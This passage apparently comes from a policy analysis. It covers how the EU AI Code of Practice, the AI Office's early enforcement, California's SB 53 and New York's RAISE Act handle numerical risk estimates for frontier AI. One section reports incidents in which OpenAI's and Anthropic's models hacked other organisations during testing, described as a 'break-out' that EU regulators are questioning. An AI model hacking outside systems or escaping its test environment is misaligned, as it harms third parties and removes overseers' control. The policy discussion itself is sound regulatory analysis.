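Numerical tiers would give the safety margin a clear meaning. Caputo and colleagues want the margin to grow with the measurement error and with the severity of the tier. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of some harm. A developer whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of three would need an estimate below about 0.33%. If the possible error were a factor of 100, the estimate would have to be below 0.01%. This would give developers a reason to gather better evidence, since a more certain estimate could make the same model acceptable.

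The memo also proposes dividing the work differently, because companies know their models but governments are better placed to find out what malicious groups want and can do. This would help estimate how many people would try to cause harm, one of the least certain inputs in the cyber and biological estimates. Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. They want to count the benefits of AI eventually, but recommend concentrating on harm until someone can measure both well enough to compare them.

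### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the AI Act but must show in some other way that it meets them.

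Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

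The first real test may come from the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organisations during testing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked both companies how they changed their risk assessments afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

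Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the AI Act covers such failures, because it exempts research. Even if the Commission wins, the case might establish only that the companies should have foreseen such a break-out, not how likely they should have thought it was.

A contract for outside help could do more for quantification. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9.08 million, split into six parts. For five of the parts, the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce "a risk model, risk scenarios, as well as corresponding thresholds". These five parts cover the code's four specified risks and "sociotechnical" risks. The research group FAR.AI leads the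 consortium that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI and SecureBio (2026) are also members.

The AI Office could use this work to write something like the Dutch coloured books, with standard scenarios and assumptions for every developer. But according to the notice, the thresholds are meant to inform further work on evaluations. They may be test scores instead of limits on harm, and the notice doesn't make them binding on developers. The AI Office also has few people to check developers' calculations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit.

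### American laws

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity but does not require a numerical estimate of probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess catastrophic risks, but they choose the capability thresholds themselves. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals by early December 2026, so no federal frontier-AI law requires a numerical probability estimate either.

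Unlike the state laws, the EU code asks developers for a probability in some form. The state laws are more specific about how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

### Should developers choose their own method?

There are good reasons to leave the method open. The code's introduction says that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and a method that regulators fixed in 2025 might already be out of date, as SaferAI's benchmarks are. Caputo and colleagues accept that some numerical estimates have unacceptably large error bars, and that damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. If every developer had to give a probability for loss of control, some would probably make up a figure and defend it as if they had measured it.

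One objection to this approach is that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes this but sees the requirement to define risk tiers in advance as a safeguard. The requirement prevents a developer from quietly relaxing its standards just before a release. The developer can still revise its framework earlier, but it must record the change, explain it and notify the AI Office.

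The code's terms are also as vague as Anthropic's "low", so two developers could both report "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" while accepting very different risks. Nor could the AI Office add their answers together to estimate the total risk. If ten developers each created an independent 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the public would face about a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Caputo and colleagues raise this problem of combined risk, which no company can see from its own assessment.

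Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. That would help with claims about test results, but an official can't verify a claim that something is "unlikely" without knowing what the developer means by the word.

Letting developers choose their method is easier to justify than accepting a single word as an estimate. Developers could keep their own methods and still report a range for probability and another for damage, using the quantitative matrix already in the code. Cyberattacks would be a sensible place to begin, because the ranges could later be checked against actual losses. The signatories could agree on a common format in the taskforce where they already meet, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code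 consistently. For loss of control, the ranges might be too wide to be much help in deciding whether to release a model, but the AI Office would at least learn how much the developers' estimates differ.
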